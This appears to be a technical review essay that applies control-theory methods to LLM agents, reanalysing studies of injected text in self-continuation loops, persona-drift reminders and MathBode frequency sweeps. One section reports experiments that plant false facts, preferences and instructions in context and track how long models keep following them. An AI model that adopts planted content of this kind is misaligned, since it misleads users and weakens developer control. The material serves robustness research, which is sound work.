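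*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* measured how single injections of text affect a loop in which a model keeps continuing its own output. In its main experiments, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, continued a piece of text for 30 steps, with each output added to the context for the next step. At step 15, the researchers injected a passage of up to 400 tokens from late in a different run, so it resembled something the model might have written itself. The loop had no user, task or tools.

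To classify where a run ended up, the study took an embedding of the last 4,000 characters of its context and sorted the embeddings into 12 clusters. It reported three main outcomes:

- Raw switching means that a run ends in a different cluster from a matching run without the injection.
- Net switching is the raw rate minus the stochastic floor, which is how often two undisturbed runs from the same starting text end in different clusters.
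- Persistent escape means that a run changes cluster when the text goes in and is still displaced at the end.

The stochastic floor was 34.7%. Each row below comes from 200 runs.

| Injected tokens | Raw switching | Net switching, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.5% | 6.8 |
| 50 | 51.0% | 16.3 |
| 80 | 57.5% | 22.8 |
| 120 | 63.0% | 28.3 |
| 200 | 62.0% | 27.3 |
| 400 | 67.0% | 32.3 |

Raw switching passed 50% at about 40 tokens, or roughly 30 words. This doesn't mean that 30 words redirected half the runs, since a third of them would have ended in a different cluster anyway. Suppose an injection redirects a share m of the runs, which then always end in a different cluster from their match, while the others disagree at the floor rate f. The raw rate r is then

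r = m + (1 − m)·f, so m = (r − f) / (1 − f)

At 40 tokens, m is about 23%, and at 400 tokens it is about 49%. Because the floor is 35%, net switching can't exceed 65 points, and the largest net effect was 32 points. The study emphasizes that net switching never reached 50 points, but that would have required a raw rate of 85%.

The 40-token figure is imprecise. Three ways of estimating it gave 36, 41 and 52 tokens, and the 95% interval for the 52-token estimate runs from 8.5 to 242. The starting texts came from only five families, and a smaller pilot suggested that the families responded differently. As the dose rose from 20 to 200 tokens, the switching rate rose from 10% to 90% for philosophical prompts but only from 30% to 40% for emotional ones, with ten runs at each dose.

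The 95% interval for the floor should also be wider than the reported 31.0% to 38.6%. The study based it on 600 pairs of undisturbed runs, but four runs from each of 50 starting texts form only 300 distinct pairs, and many of those share a run.

One way to reduce the floor is to have the two runs share everything up to the disturbance. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) starts paired agent runs from the same task state and changes only what the agent observes, for example by showing it outdated information. The runs can't diverge before the disturbance, though random sampling can still separate them afterward.

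The dose study also tested a loop closer to a conversation, in which GPT-4o mini alternated between playing a curious user and a helpful assistant. The final cluster changed in 70% of runs with 20 tokens of off-topic text and in 58% of runs with 400 tokens. If the text were causing most of these changes, the longer text should have led to more of them. Much of the 70% may therefore be random variation. The 34.7% floor comes from the continuation loop and may not apply to dialogue, so an agent experiment needs to measure its own floor.

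### Did the displaced runs stay displaced?

The study used two definitions of persistent escape. The looser one requires a run to change cluster at the injection and end outside its original cluster. The stricter one requires it to end in the cluster it entered at the injection.

It also compared a limited-memory loop, which kept only the latest 12,000 characters, with a full-history loop, which kept everything. Each percentage in the table is a share of all runs.

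| Memory | Injected tokens | Changed cluster at injection | Ended outside original cluster | Ended in the same new cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 400 | 34.5% | 28% | 16% |
| Full | 200 | 41% | 31% | 18% |
| Full | 400 | 68% | 53% | 29% |
| Full | 1,000 | 90% | 69% | 41% |
| Full | 1,500 | 94% | 79% | 51% |
| Full | 3,000 | 96% | 78% | 41% |

Under limited memory, 69 of 200 runs changed cluster at the injection. By the end, 32 were still in the new cluster, 24 had moved to another and 13 had returned to the original. The looser escape rate, which includes the first two groups, is therefore 28%, although the study reports about 36%. With full history, the escape rate passed 50% near 400 tokens and leveled off at 75–80%.

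*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* attributes the difference between the two policies to forgetting. According to the paper, when memory is limited, the injected text drops out of the context within 10 to 15 steps, and the loop drifts back. The published numbers don't support this explanation for 400-token injections. The model wrote about 600 characters per step, so it added only about 8,400 characters in the 14 steps after the injection. The injected passage, about 1,600 characters long, would still have been in the context at the end.

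The two policies also differed before the memory limit could have had any effect. At step 15, the context held about 10,000 characters, so it was still under the limit even with the injection. Yet 34.5% of runs changed cluster with limited memory and 68% with full history. Among the runs that changed cluster, later outcomes were almost the same. 81% of those with limited memory and 78% of those with full history ended outside their original cluster. The early difference may have arisen because the clusters differed between the two experiments. With another clustering method, 68.5% of the limited-memory runs changed cluster at the injection.

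The high escape rates at larger doses have a different problem. A 1,500-token passage (about 6,000 characters) fills the whole measurement window, so nearly every run "changes cluster" at the injection. Any run that ends outside its original cluster then counts as an escape, even if it would have drifted there without the injection. The study didn't subtract a floor from this rate or test limited memory above 400 tokens.

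The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from extending the full-history runs by 50 steps. After 1,500 injected tokens, 51% of runs were in the same new cluster at step 29, and 53% were there at step 79. The share showed no sign of decay, as one would expect if text that stays in the context acts as a lasting input. But when the study used a stricter measure, classifying runs by their latest output alone, the escape rate was at most 36% at any dose.

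### Showing text once or writing it into the context

Another experiment shows more clearly how much the rule for updating the context matters. It used the continuation loop, which appends each output to the context, and two loops that replace the entire context with each output. One of these two paraphrased its previous output at every step, and the other summarized and then negated it.

The study injected text in two ways. In the overwrite version, the passage replaced the model's output at step 15. In the insert version, the model read the passage while writing its output, and the software then deleted the passage and kept the output. The table shows how often runs ended in a different cluster from their match, with 50 runs per condition.

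| Loop | Injected tokens | Overwrite | Insert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Append | 80 | 54% | 40% |
| Append | 200 | 70% | 36% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 80 | 92% | 32% |
| Replace, paraphrase | 200 | 98% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 80 | 90% | 18% |
| Replace, summarize and negate | 200 | 92% | 12% |

Overwriting makes the replace loops look extremely fragile because the injected passage becomes their whole context, and nothing remains of the earlier run. In control theory terms, the experimenter has reset the state instead of applying an input to it. In the append loop, the passage joins about 10,000 characters of earlier text, and overwriting has a smaller effect.

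The insert version is the closest to an impulse, because the model sees the passage only once. The passage can affect later steps only through the output the model wrote while reading it. In the append loop, the insert rates of 40% and 36% are barely above the 34.7% floor from the main experiment. The floor may have been lower here, since off-topic text and random words produced switching rates of only 18–24% in a similar small experiment. With 50 runs, each rate also has a margin of error of about 14 points. Even so, one exposure seems to have had at most a modest effect on where these runs ended. The comparison doesn't rule out a large immediate effect that faded before the final step.

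Compaction works much like a replace loop because it replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. If the summary includes a disruptive message, that message may gain influence as the text that competed with it disappears. An experimenter who sends an impulse shortly before compaction should therefore check how much of it remains in the summary and how it is described.

The study proposes a way to separate these routes, although it has not run the full design. For an agent, the four conditions would be no message, a message that the agent reads once before the software deletes it, a message that enters the context only after the agent's reply, and a message that the agent reads and the software keeps. The last is an ordinary conversation. If the message has nearly the same lasting effect when the software deletes it, the agent's own replies must be carrying most of that effect. (If the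 system is linear, the effects of reading and keeping should also add up.)

None of these experiments measured persona, goal adherence or refusal. A separate language model examined the clusters in the continuation loop and found that they mainly reflected register, such as sentimental narrative or technical tutorial. An agent could therefore move to a different cluster while still following its instructions, or break a rule without changing its style. The detailed dose measurements also come from only one model, although GPT-4.1 nano showed the same broad differences between loops.

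### Planted content up to 20 turns later

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, tested for particular behaviors instead of clusters. The experiment planted a false fact, a preference (such as always recommending one programming language), a writing style, or an instruction at turn 0. It continued with unrelated user messages and, at intervals up to turn 20, asked questions designed to bring out the planted behavior. A judge model decided whether each answer showed the behavior.

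The table shows how many answers did so at the first and last tests, out of five per cell in the 20-turn experiment and ten per cell in a shorter experiment with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Planted content | Qwen2.5-coder 3B and 7B (each), turns 0 → 20 | GPT-4o mini, turns 0 → 20 | Llama 3.1 8B, turns 0 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | 0 → 5 of 5 | 0 → 0 of 5 | 0 → 0 of 10 |
| Preference | 5 → 5 of 5 | 5 → 5 of 5 | 10 → 10 of 10 |
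| Style | 5 → 0 of 5 | 3 → 5 of 5 | 9 → 1 of 10 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 of 5 | 0 → 5 of 5 | 10 → 10 of 10 |

The planted preference persisted in every model. Style, the closest of the four to persona, disappeared from both Qwen models and nearly disappeared from Llama, but became more common in GPT-4o mini. Wang suggests that models can reject a false fact by checking it against what they already know, but have nothing to check a preference against. This explanation doesn't fit the Qwen models, since both ended up repeating the false fact.

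In three of the twelve cells of the 20-turn experiment, the behavior was absent at turn 0 and present in all five answers at turn 20. Testing only the first reply would have missed the effect of the planted content in these cells. A first-order system can't respond to an impulse this way, because its response is largest at the start and then fades. It can, however, rise to a lasting level when the input lasts. The input may have lasted here, since Wang's methods of planting content include adding it to the system prompt, which normally stays in place throughout a session.

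Only Llama's style result allows a rough estimate of half-life. If the decline from 90% to 10% was exponential, the share halved about every 3.2 turns. Allowing only for the uncertainty in the turn-10 figure, the half-life could be from 1.8 to 8.5 turns. Wang fits no half-lives to the 20-turn results because almost every cell was unanimous and the curves were step functions.

Five matching answers are weak evidence. Even if all five show a behavior, the 95% interval for its true rate extends down to 57%. The five answers also came from different versions of the task, with sampling randomness turned off, so they show whether the result holds when the wording changes, but not how often identical sessions would diverge.

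The 20-turn experiment had no matched conversations without planted content. In a separate experiment on Llama and a Gemini model, Wang found none of the planted behaviors without an injection, which makes false positives less likely. But the behavior of Qwen and GPT-4o mini could have changed over 20 turns for other reasons. The 20-turn experiment also recorded only whether a model adopted the planted content, not whether its wider persona, commitment to a task or readiness to refuse had changed.

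### When the average describes no single run

In Wang's 20-turn experiment, two of the three models went from never adopting the false fact to always adopting it, and the third never adopted it. The average adoption rate therefore rises from zero to two thirds. A curve fitted to this average would describe the mixture of models, and its time constant would have no clear meaning for any of them.

Runs of the same agent can also differ in this way. *AgentPerturb* (2026) compared matched agent runs with and without disturbances, using measures such as tool calls and token counts. In a typical pair, the disturbance made little difference, and the median ratio of disturbed to undisturbed values stayed between 0.82 and 1.11. For two kinds of disturbance, the average ratio for input tokens was close to 2 because a few runs fell into long loops, even though more than half the disturbed runs processed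 fewer input tokens than their undisturbed matches.

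## How long does a reminder keep working?

A reminder is a message meant to bring an agent's behavior back toward what its user or developer wants. Like a disruptive message, it is an input, so a researcher can ask how large its effect is, how long the effect lasts and which part of the message causes it.

The effect of a reminder lasted much longer in one 2026 study than in another. In *ContextEcho*, a reminder that stayed in the context showed no loss of effect after about 100 more messages. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, the software removed each reminder after one reply, and most of the effect seems to have disappeared within a few turns. A lasting input should have a longer effect than a brief one, although the studies also used different models and scores.

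### One reminder, 100 messages later

The reminder in *ContextEcho* is about 78 tokens long and consists of two exchanges with scripted model replies. In the first, the user tells the model that it is an AI assistant with no aesthetic preferences, no continuity between sessions and no opinions about its relationship with the user. In the second, the user asks for one-line commands without an introduction and gives an example.

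A small test with Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed up to 20 routine coding exchanges between the reminder and the test questions. All five answers scored 3, the maximum, at every distance.

The larger test used Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers inserted the reminder into recorded coding sessions, replayed up to 100 or more of the assistant messages that followed, and then put the usual questions to a copy. They inserted it either once or every 30 messages. Other runs received one of these insertions instead:

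- The same instruction stated twice, once before the session history and once just before the test question, without the example.
- A placebo with the same four-message structure but unrelated content, such as converting two kilometers to meters.
- The session's original goal, repeated word for word.

The table shows average scores for ten sessions, pooling tests made immediately after the insertion with tests made far from it.

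| Insertion | Score (0–3) |
|---|---|
| Same instruction, stated twice | 2.99 |
| Reminder with example | 2.91 |
| Placebo: numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: note headings | 1.90 |
| None | 1.54 |

The reminder beat the unit-conversion placebo by 0.83 points immediately and by 0.99 points at the far distance. *ContextEcho* treats the unit-conversion task as its best matched placebo and leaves out an earlier placebo, numbered lists, which scored higher. Against the lists, the reminder's pooled margin would be 0.75 points.

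The instruction stated twice scored highest, but its second copy always came just before the question, so this result doesn't show how long a reminder keeps working.

Restating the goal had a weaker effect, which faded toward the level without any insertion. The test questions measured persona, so goal reminders may still help an agent stay on task. An agent could talk freely about its favorite programming language and still pursue its goal.

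One hundred messages may also span only 9 to 13 turns, assuming each assistant message is one agent step and turns have as many steps as in *ContextEcho*'s three main sessions.

### Why the flat curve gives no half-life

The model scored 2.91 out of 3 with the reminder, so close to the maximum that the reminder's effect could have weakened a lot without lowering the score. Suppose the underlying effect is 6 points when the reminder arrives and halves every 50 messages. After 100 messages, 1.5 points remain. Added to the 1.54 points that the model scores without a reminder, this makes 3.04, so the judge would give the maximum both at the start and after 100 messages, and the effect would look permanent.

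The reminder's margin over the placebo grew from 0.83 to 0.99, but that isn't evidence that the reminder became stronger either. The margin would widen if the reminder's score stayed near the ceiling while the placebo's effect faded.

Ceilings can also hide changes when nobody sends a reminder. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) tested whether models could recall a task's constraints and whether they followed them. Under a prompt that put pressure on the model, Gemini Flash-Lite's recall stayed at the top of the scale for all five turns, while the share of runs with an adherence score below 4 rose from 42% to 87%.

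*ContextEcho* ran another experiment with more room to detect fading. Sonnet 5 had to produce output in four strict formats, and a program checked the results. Without a reminder, the model passed 82% of the tests at both distances. The reminder raised the pass rate by 12.9 percentage points immediately but by only 3.3 points about 100 messages later. If the decline was exponential, the reminder's effect had a half-life of about 51 messages.

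That figure is uncertain because it comes from only two points and the results differ across the four formats. For YAML, a format for configuration files, the gain grew from 18 to 32 points. For two other formats, a gain of 15 points turned into a loss. The reminder's effect on format may also fade faster than its effect on persona, so the figure can't substitute for the missing persona half-life. It still shows that the same reminder in the same model can seem permanent on one measure and temporary on another.

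Replaying recorded sessions also leaves out the agent's improved replies. In a live session, those replies would enter the context and might help sustain the reminder's effect.

### What part of the reminder does the work?

The full reminder raised the persona score by 1.37 points. The placebos, which contained nothing about the model's persona, raised it by 0.36 to 0.62 points, so between a quarter and a little under half of the reminder's effect could come from any short, orderly exchange that interrupts the coding session. The rest seems to depend on the reminder's content.

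The reminder's content made almost no difference on the format tests. Averaged over both distances, the pass rate was 90.2% with the identity reminder and 89.4% with the placebo, a unit-conversion question about kilometers. Without the placebo, a researcher would have attributed the effect to the identity reminder's content.

An experiment that tested the two halves of the reminder separately showed more clearly that they are two inputs acting mostly on different outputs. The identity sentence alone brought persona scores to about 3, but the models followed the one-line command format only about 30% of the time. The example alone brought format compliance to about 95% but left persona scores at their drifted level.

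The identity sentence also nearly supplies the answers to the test questions. It states that the model has no aesthetic preferences, and one question asks what kind of code the model finds most beautiful. A model can score 3 by following that sentence, even if the rest of its persona has drifted.

The scores for older models support this reading. Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.83 after the real session and 1.47 after meaningless filler, but 3.00 with the reminder. Opus 4.1 had barely drifted, yet its score rose from 0.93 to 2.77 with the reminder. The reminder pushed both models well past their undrifted level. *ContextEcho* therefore calls it a generic compliance amplifier, not an antidote to drift.

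### Why repetition added little

Repeating the reminder every 30 messages made little difference to the persona score. The latest copy was only about ten messages old at the 100-message mark, so if the effect of a single reminder had visibly faded by then, repetition should have raised the score. But a single copy had already brought the score close to its maximum. The first copy also remained in the context, so the later copies added to a continuing input.

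Longer reminders had the same limit. A version of about 30 tokens, with only the identity sentence, reached the maximum in three of four Claude models. A version of about 200 tokens did no better than the standard one.

These results are useful to a developer who wants the cheapest reminder that works. They are much less useful for system identification, because a researcher can't tell from a saturated score whether two reminders have twice the effect of one. Measuring that requires a weaker reminder or a harder test, so that the score stays near the middle of its range.

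Placement is easier to study because it changed the score even near the maximum. In all four Claude models, the reminder worked better as a recent user message than the same identity content did in the system prompt. The difference was largest for Sonnet 4.5, which scored 3.00 with the user message and 2.57 with the system prompt. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes the coding agent OpenDev, also reports that agents followed reminders sent as user messages more often than those sent as system messages.

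### Reminders that disappear after one reply

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* uses an input closer to a true impulse because it deletes the reminder after the model replies, so any later effect has to come through that reply.

The researchers ran 1,200 conversations in which a model played a student with high or moderate ADHD symptoms, talking to a friend about the school day. They used GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 messages, or 14 turns. After every two turns, four judge models rated the symptoms visible in just those two turns, on a scale from 0 to 54. Rating the whole conversation so far would have smoothed the scores.

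The study compared three kinds of reminder. The first repeated the full persona description, and the second was a fixed two-sentence request to remember the persona. For the third, a monitor model compared the latest ratings on each symptom with those from the first two turns, then wrote an instruction for the situation.

Scheduled reminders came after turns 4, 8 and 12. Triggered reminders could come after turns 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, but only if the total score had moved at least about 4.3 points from its first value. The average starting scores were between 26.2 and 27.5.

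| Reminder | Timing | Median number sent | Final score | Slower decline than with no reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 7.6 | – |
| Two sentences | Fixed | 3 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two sentences | Triggered | 5 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona | Fixed | 3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona | Triggered | 4 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Written for the situation | Triggered | 3 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column compares rates of decline from turn 4 onward, after the reminders began. Every kind of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. For the moderate persona taken alone, the two-sentence reminder had no statistically significant effect.

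On the fixed schedule, the scores followed a sawtooth pattern. With the full persona description, they rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals that contained a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 points across intervals that didn't. This comparison exaggerates the effect of reminders because the intervals without one include the steep drop at the start of each conversation.

### Estimating the half-life of a one-reply reminder

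A follow-up experiment allows a better estimate. The researchers ran 200 more conversations for each of the two fixed texts, with reminders after turns 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12. At turn 12, these conversations had last received a reminder after turn 10, while those on the original schedule had last received one after turn 8. Both groups then received a reminder after turn 12.

Both groups received the same input from then on, so a first-order model predicts that the gap between them should shrink, with each step multiplying it by the carry-over coefficient. The following estimates come from the published averages.

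| Reminder | Gap at turn 12 | Gap at turn 14 | Share left after two turns | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 3.43 points | 1.25 points | 36% | 1.4 turns |
| Full persona | 4.59 points | 0.33 points | 7% | 0.5 turns |

These half-lives are rough estimates. If scores varied equally under both schedules, the gaps at turn 14 have margins of error of about 1.4 and 2.0 points, so the lasting effect could be zero. The data also fit half-lives of up to about five turns for the two sentences and two turns for the full persona. The researchers ran the two schedules separately, so some of the gap may have other causes.

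Even so, the two extra reminders made little difference by the end. In these conversations, seeing a reminder once clearly affected the next two turns but had at most a modest effect later. A developer who deletes reminders to save space should therefore expect to send them often.

### Fixed schedules or triggers?

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, using a trigger to send reminders only when needed led to at least as many reminders as sending them without one. With the same reminder text, triggering also gave no significant overall advantage (p = 0.77 after correction for multiple tests).

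One reason is that the trigger was too sensitive, and a trigger that fires at nearly every check works much like a fixed schedule. Without reminders, scores fell by about 8 points between the first two ratings, nearly twice the threshold, so many conversations must have crossed it at the first opportunity.

A reminder triggered by drift also comes late, because the behavior must change before the reminder is sent. Triggered reminders did better than the fixed schedule at turns 8 and 12, but the fixed schedule had sent no recent reminder before those ratings. The triggered reminders may have done better there because they were recent, rather than because they were sent in response to drift.

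The instructions written for the situation did far better, but the study doesn't show why. The monitor model was given the recent conversation and how far each symptom had moved, and the judges then scored the agent on the same 18 symptoms, so the agent may have improved on the questionnaire more than in its general portrayal of the student. The study also didn't test these instructions on a fixed schedule, so the effects of their text and timing can't be separated. This was still the only condition in which the content of the correction depended on the size and direction of the error, as it does in most feedback controllers.

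Coding agents can be given reminders before they drift. OpenDev has eight detectors that watch for particular events and insert a short reminder just before a decision the agent would otherwise be likely to get wrong. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on three software engineering benchmarks. It compared a reminder visible throughout the task with reminders that appeared after a relevant event, such as a failed command, and applied only to the next decision.

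Both permanent and triggered reminders helped the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B at every stage of training tested. Triggered reminders generally helped more, and using both worked best. After the model was trained to follow instructions, using both raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 4.9 percentage points. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the permanent reminder described test failures from an earlier attempt and the triggered ones responded to current events.

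A reminder's effect also depends on whether the model acts on it. Luo and colleagues found that the original model corrected or avoided the error after 46% of reminders. Training on examples of coding work raised this rate to 49%, and further training on following reminders raised it to 77%. Some of these corrections would presumably have happened without a reminder, so the rates don't directly measure the effect of reminders.

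Another option is to repeat the reminder at a fixed interval, based on how quickly the model stops following an instruction. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models several formatting rules at turn 2. Mistral Large 3's compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, but the model included a required ID number in every tested response. Each reply containing the ID may have served as a reminder for the next one, while a reply without bullet points left no such example.

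Gamage suggests restating the rules at least every ten turns for this model, based on when compliance fell below 50% in a version of the test with extra tool descriptions. Gamage calculated this interval but didn't test it. The calculation assumes that a restated rule works as well as a new one, even though the context by then contains many replies that broke it. One interval also may not suit every instruction, since the ID rule needed no reminder.

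A trigger also makes a reminder's effect harder to measure. It fires when the score is unusually low, and noise alone can produce a return to more typical scores, as in the regressions by Dongre and colleagues. That return looks like an effect of the reminder. A researcher can avoid this problem by keeping the trigger but randomly withholding the reminder in half the cases where it fires. Comparing the two halves over the next several turns would show how large the effect is and how fast it fades.

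## What can a periodic input show?

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, reminders arrived every four turns, and the scores rose and fell in a sawtooth. Those reminders were a periodic input, but three per conversation are too few for a frequency analysis. A longer periodic input can separate effects that fade quickly from effects that build up slowly, even when the same message causes both. The clearest use of periodic inputs on language models so far is Wang's *MathBode* (2025), which used mathematics problems. The models it tested probably had no memory from one step to the next, so their phase errors are poor evidence of delay.

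### Separating fast and slow effects

Suppose a hostile message affects an agent's tone through a quick reaction with a carry-over coefficient of 0.2 and a slow buildup with a half-life of ten turns. Under constant hostility, each effect would eventually shift the tone by 0.5. After a single message, however, the quick effect shifts the tone by 0.40 on the next turn and the slow one by only 0.03, which would be very hard to detect.

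A sine wave makes the slow effect easier to see:

| Hostility completes a cycle every | Size of quick effect | Size of slow effect |
|---|---|---|
| never (constant) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 64 turns | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 16 turns | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 4 turns | 0.39 | 0.02 |

When the input repeats every four turns, the response is almost entirely the quick reaction, but when it repeats every 64 turns, the slow effect is more than half as large as the quick one. The two effects peak at different times, so the combined response is smaller than the sum of their sizes. By measuring the response at several periods, a researcher can work out how large each effect is and how fast it fades.

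*Simple Digital Controls from Approximate Plant Models* (2022) describes the standard calculation for these values. It starts from the model's transfer function H(z), which is 0.5 / (z − 0.8) for the 0.8 equation. Replacing z with e^(iω), where ω is the frequency in radians per turn, gives a complex number. The size of that number is the gain, and its angle is the phase.

The calculation assumes an LTI system. An LTI model can approximate a nonlinear system near a stable equilibrium or under weak disturbances (*The Frequency Response of Networks as Open Systems*, 2025). This is a reason to use a mild input, such as a small change in the user's tone.

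### What sampling by turns allows

If the experimenter sets the tone once per turn, the shortest possible cycle is two turns, one high and one low. Any wave faster than that would look like a slower one. For example, a wave with a period of 4/3 turns has the same values at whole turns as an inverted wave with a period of four turns.

Even a two-turn period is a poor choice. A sine wave that starts at its midpoint would be at its midpoint on every turn, so the input would never change. Starting it elsewhere makes the input alternate, but the response can then only be in step with the input or opposite to it, which isn't enough to measure a phase.

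The length of the run limits what a researcher can learn about slow effects. In a run of N turns, the waves that complete a whole number of cycles have frequencies 1/N cycles per turn apart, and a researcher can't cleanly separate waves whose frequencies are closer than that. With 64 turns, the available periods are 64, 32, 21.3, 16 and so on down to 2. Only three of these 32 periods are longer than 20 turns, so the run would give very little detail about effects that last for dozens of turns, though plenty about fast ones.

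Ordinary drift can also look like a slow wave. If a score falls steadily by one point over the run, fitting a sine wave to it gives an amplitude of about 0.32 points at one cycle per run and 0.08 points at four. The slowest waves, which are the most useful for finding long memory, are therefore also the easiest to confuse with drift.

### Sine waves in mathematics problems

*MathBode* varied one number in a mathematics problem according to

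p[t] = p₀ + ε sin(ωt + φ₀)

where p₀ is the middle value, ε is the size of the swing and φ₀ sets where the wave starts. Each sweep had 64 steps and completed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 cycles. One sweep in the dataset on Hugging Face asks the model to solve px + 3 = 27 for x, while p moves between 3.9 and 4.1.

There were five families of problems: linear equations, pairs of linear equations, compound interest, similar triangles, and the ratio p/(p + k). For each sweep, Wang fitted the same curve to the model's answers and to the exact answers:

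a sin ωt + b cos ωt + c

The amplitude is √(a² + b²), and the phase is the angle whose tangent is b/a, in the quadrant given by the signs of a and b. The gain is the model's amplitude divided by the exact amplitude, and the phase error is the difference between the two phases. A perfect solver has a gain of 1 and a phase error of 0.

The overall score in the table combines gain and phase at four and eight cycles, and higher is better. The other columns are average errors at those two frequencies.

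| Model | Overall score | Gain error, compound interest | Phase error, pairs of equations | Phase error, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.834 | 0.05 | 26.4° | 0.01° |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.782 | 0.32 | 2.6° | 0.01° |
| GPT-4o | 0.778 | 6.82 | 7.4° | 0.01° |
| Llama 4 | 0.644 | 6.51 | 4.5° | 0.38° |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 0.360 | 8.42 | 42.4° | 58.4° |

All five models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4o's gain error of 6.82 means its answers swung nearly eight times as far as they should have.

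The wording of the compound interest problems may have contributed to these errors. One prompt in the main dataset on Hugging Face asks for "the compound interest" on $100 at 8% for six years. The expected answer is $158.69, which is the final balance, while the interest alone is $58.69. A model that always gave only the interest would still have a perfect gain and phase, because every answer would be too low by the same $100. But if a model switched between the two interpretations, its answers would jump by $100, while the correct answers in the sweep may stay within about $3 of their midpoint.

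Wang concludes that most models behave like a low-pass filter, which transmits slow changes better than fast ones. Gain fell as frequency rose for linear equations and compound interest, and phase lag typically grew. The dataset pages call phase "reasoning lag".

### Why the phase errors probably aren't delays

A model can lag behind its input only if something carries over from earlier steps. Each prompt in the dataset is a complete question and contains no earlier questions or answers. The dataset's description calls the prompt the full text to send to the model. The 64 steps therefore appear to be 64 separate requests, and the step number is only a label the researcher uses to order the answers.

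Suppose the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, so its answer is a fixed function f(p). In a one-cycle sweep that starts at φ₀ = 0, p rises and then returns through the same values. Step t has the same prompt as step 32 − t in the first half of the sweep and step 96 − t in the second half. For example, steps 1 and 31 both have p = 4.009801714032956.

The cosine has opposite signs at these paired steps, since cos(π − ωt) = −cos ωt. Now consider the fitted cosine coefficient:

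b = (2/64) Σ f(p[t]) cos ωt

The two answers in each pair are equal, so their contributions to b cancel, b is zero, and only a sin ωt is left. This term is either in phase with the input or inverted, depending on the sign of a. The exact answers are also a fixed function of p, so the phase error must be 0° or 180°, however wrong the model's arithmetic is.

On compound interest, the answers from Mixtral and GPT-4o were far too large in amplitude but correctly timed. Mixtral's gain error was 8.42, while the phase errors were only 0.04° for Mixtral and 0.24° for GPT-4o.

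Other phase errors need a different explanation. Mixtral's 58.4° on the ratio problems would correspond to a delay of 1.3 steps at eight cycles or 2.6 steps at four. Several things could produce such a number without any memory:

- **Averaging inverted sweeps.** If a third of the sweeps were inverted and the rest were in phase, the average error would be 60°.
- **Irregular mistakes.** The full benchmark also starts waves at 120° and 240°. Those sweeps don't contain the same matching pairs of prompts, so scattered arithmetic errors no longer cancel and can shift the fitted phase.
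- **Different answers to the same prompt.** Wang turned off random sampling, but this doesn't guarantee identical answers. *Chaos in reason* (2026) cites evidence that rounding in the hardware, and the way it groups requests into batches, can make outputs diverge.

The low-pass result has a similar problem. If the answers depend smoothly on p, the gain should be almost the same at every frequency, because each sweep covers the same range. But the frequency also determines which questions the model receives. At 16 cycles, a sweep that starts at 0° contains only three different questions, which in the linear equation example have p = 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. At one cycle, most values of p have many decimal places. The gain could change with frequency just because some of the arithmetic is easier.

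Sending the same questions in random order would test for memory. The researcher would put the answers back in the original question order before fitting the curve. The phase error should change if the model is reacting to earlier questions, and stay the same apart from random variation if the requests are independent.

*MathBode* is still useful as a test of arithmetic, since its gains reveal errors that an accuracy score could miss. Wang also recommends more varied inputs to distinguish memory from nonlinearity.

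### Harmonics as a sign of nonlinearity

Unlike an LTI system, a nonlinear one can change the shape of a sine wave. *Frequency Response of Nonlinear Systems* (Moreschini and Scandella, 2026) therefore uses a measure of distortion alongside gain and phase. All three can depend on the input's size as well as its frequency.

The distortion consists of harmonics, which are waves at two, three or more times the input frequency. Suppose an agent's tone responds as y = u + cu², where u is the user's tone relative to neutral. If u = A sin ωt, then

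y = A sin ωt + cA²/2 − (cA²/2) cos 2ωt

The last term, the second harmonic, is cA/2 times as large as the main wave, so doubling the input's amplitude doubles this ratio. The middle term raises the average score, which a researcher could mistake for ordinary drift.

*MathBode* used the ratio of the second harmonic to the main wave as a check for nonlinearity. The ratio was near zero for similar triangles and highest for problems involving compounding or linked equations. But a correct solver can also produce harmonics. For example, the solution to px + 3 = 27 is x = 24/p, which isn't a linear function of p. Even perfect answers therefore have a second harmonic about 1.25% the size of the main wave in the sweep of p from 3.9 to 4.1.

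Distortion that affects the top and bottom of the wave equally, as when scores hit both ends of a judge's scale, appears in the third harmonic, not the second. If the input has a period of four turns, the third harmonic has a period of 4/3 turns and looks like part of the main response. The two are easy to separate with an input period of eight turns.

Gain and phase are also meaningful only if the response settles into a repeating pattern. *Nonlinear Bandwidth and Bode Diagrams based on Scaled Relative Graphs* (Krebbekx, Tóth and Das, 2025) shows that this happens in time-invariant nonlinear systems if the difference between any two outputs is at most a fixed multiple of the difference between the inputs. *Nonlinear Bode Diagrams for MIMO Systems* (2026) calls systems with repeating responses "period-preserving". Nobody has established that agents have this property, so an experimenter should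 compare successive cycles before averaging them.

### Oscillation without a periodic input

A forced response has the same period as the input and dies away when the input becomes constant, whereas a self-sustained oscillation has its own period and continues under a constant input. If an agent alternated between short and long replies on its own, an experimenter who also alternated the user's tone could mistake the oscillation for a response to the tone.

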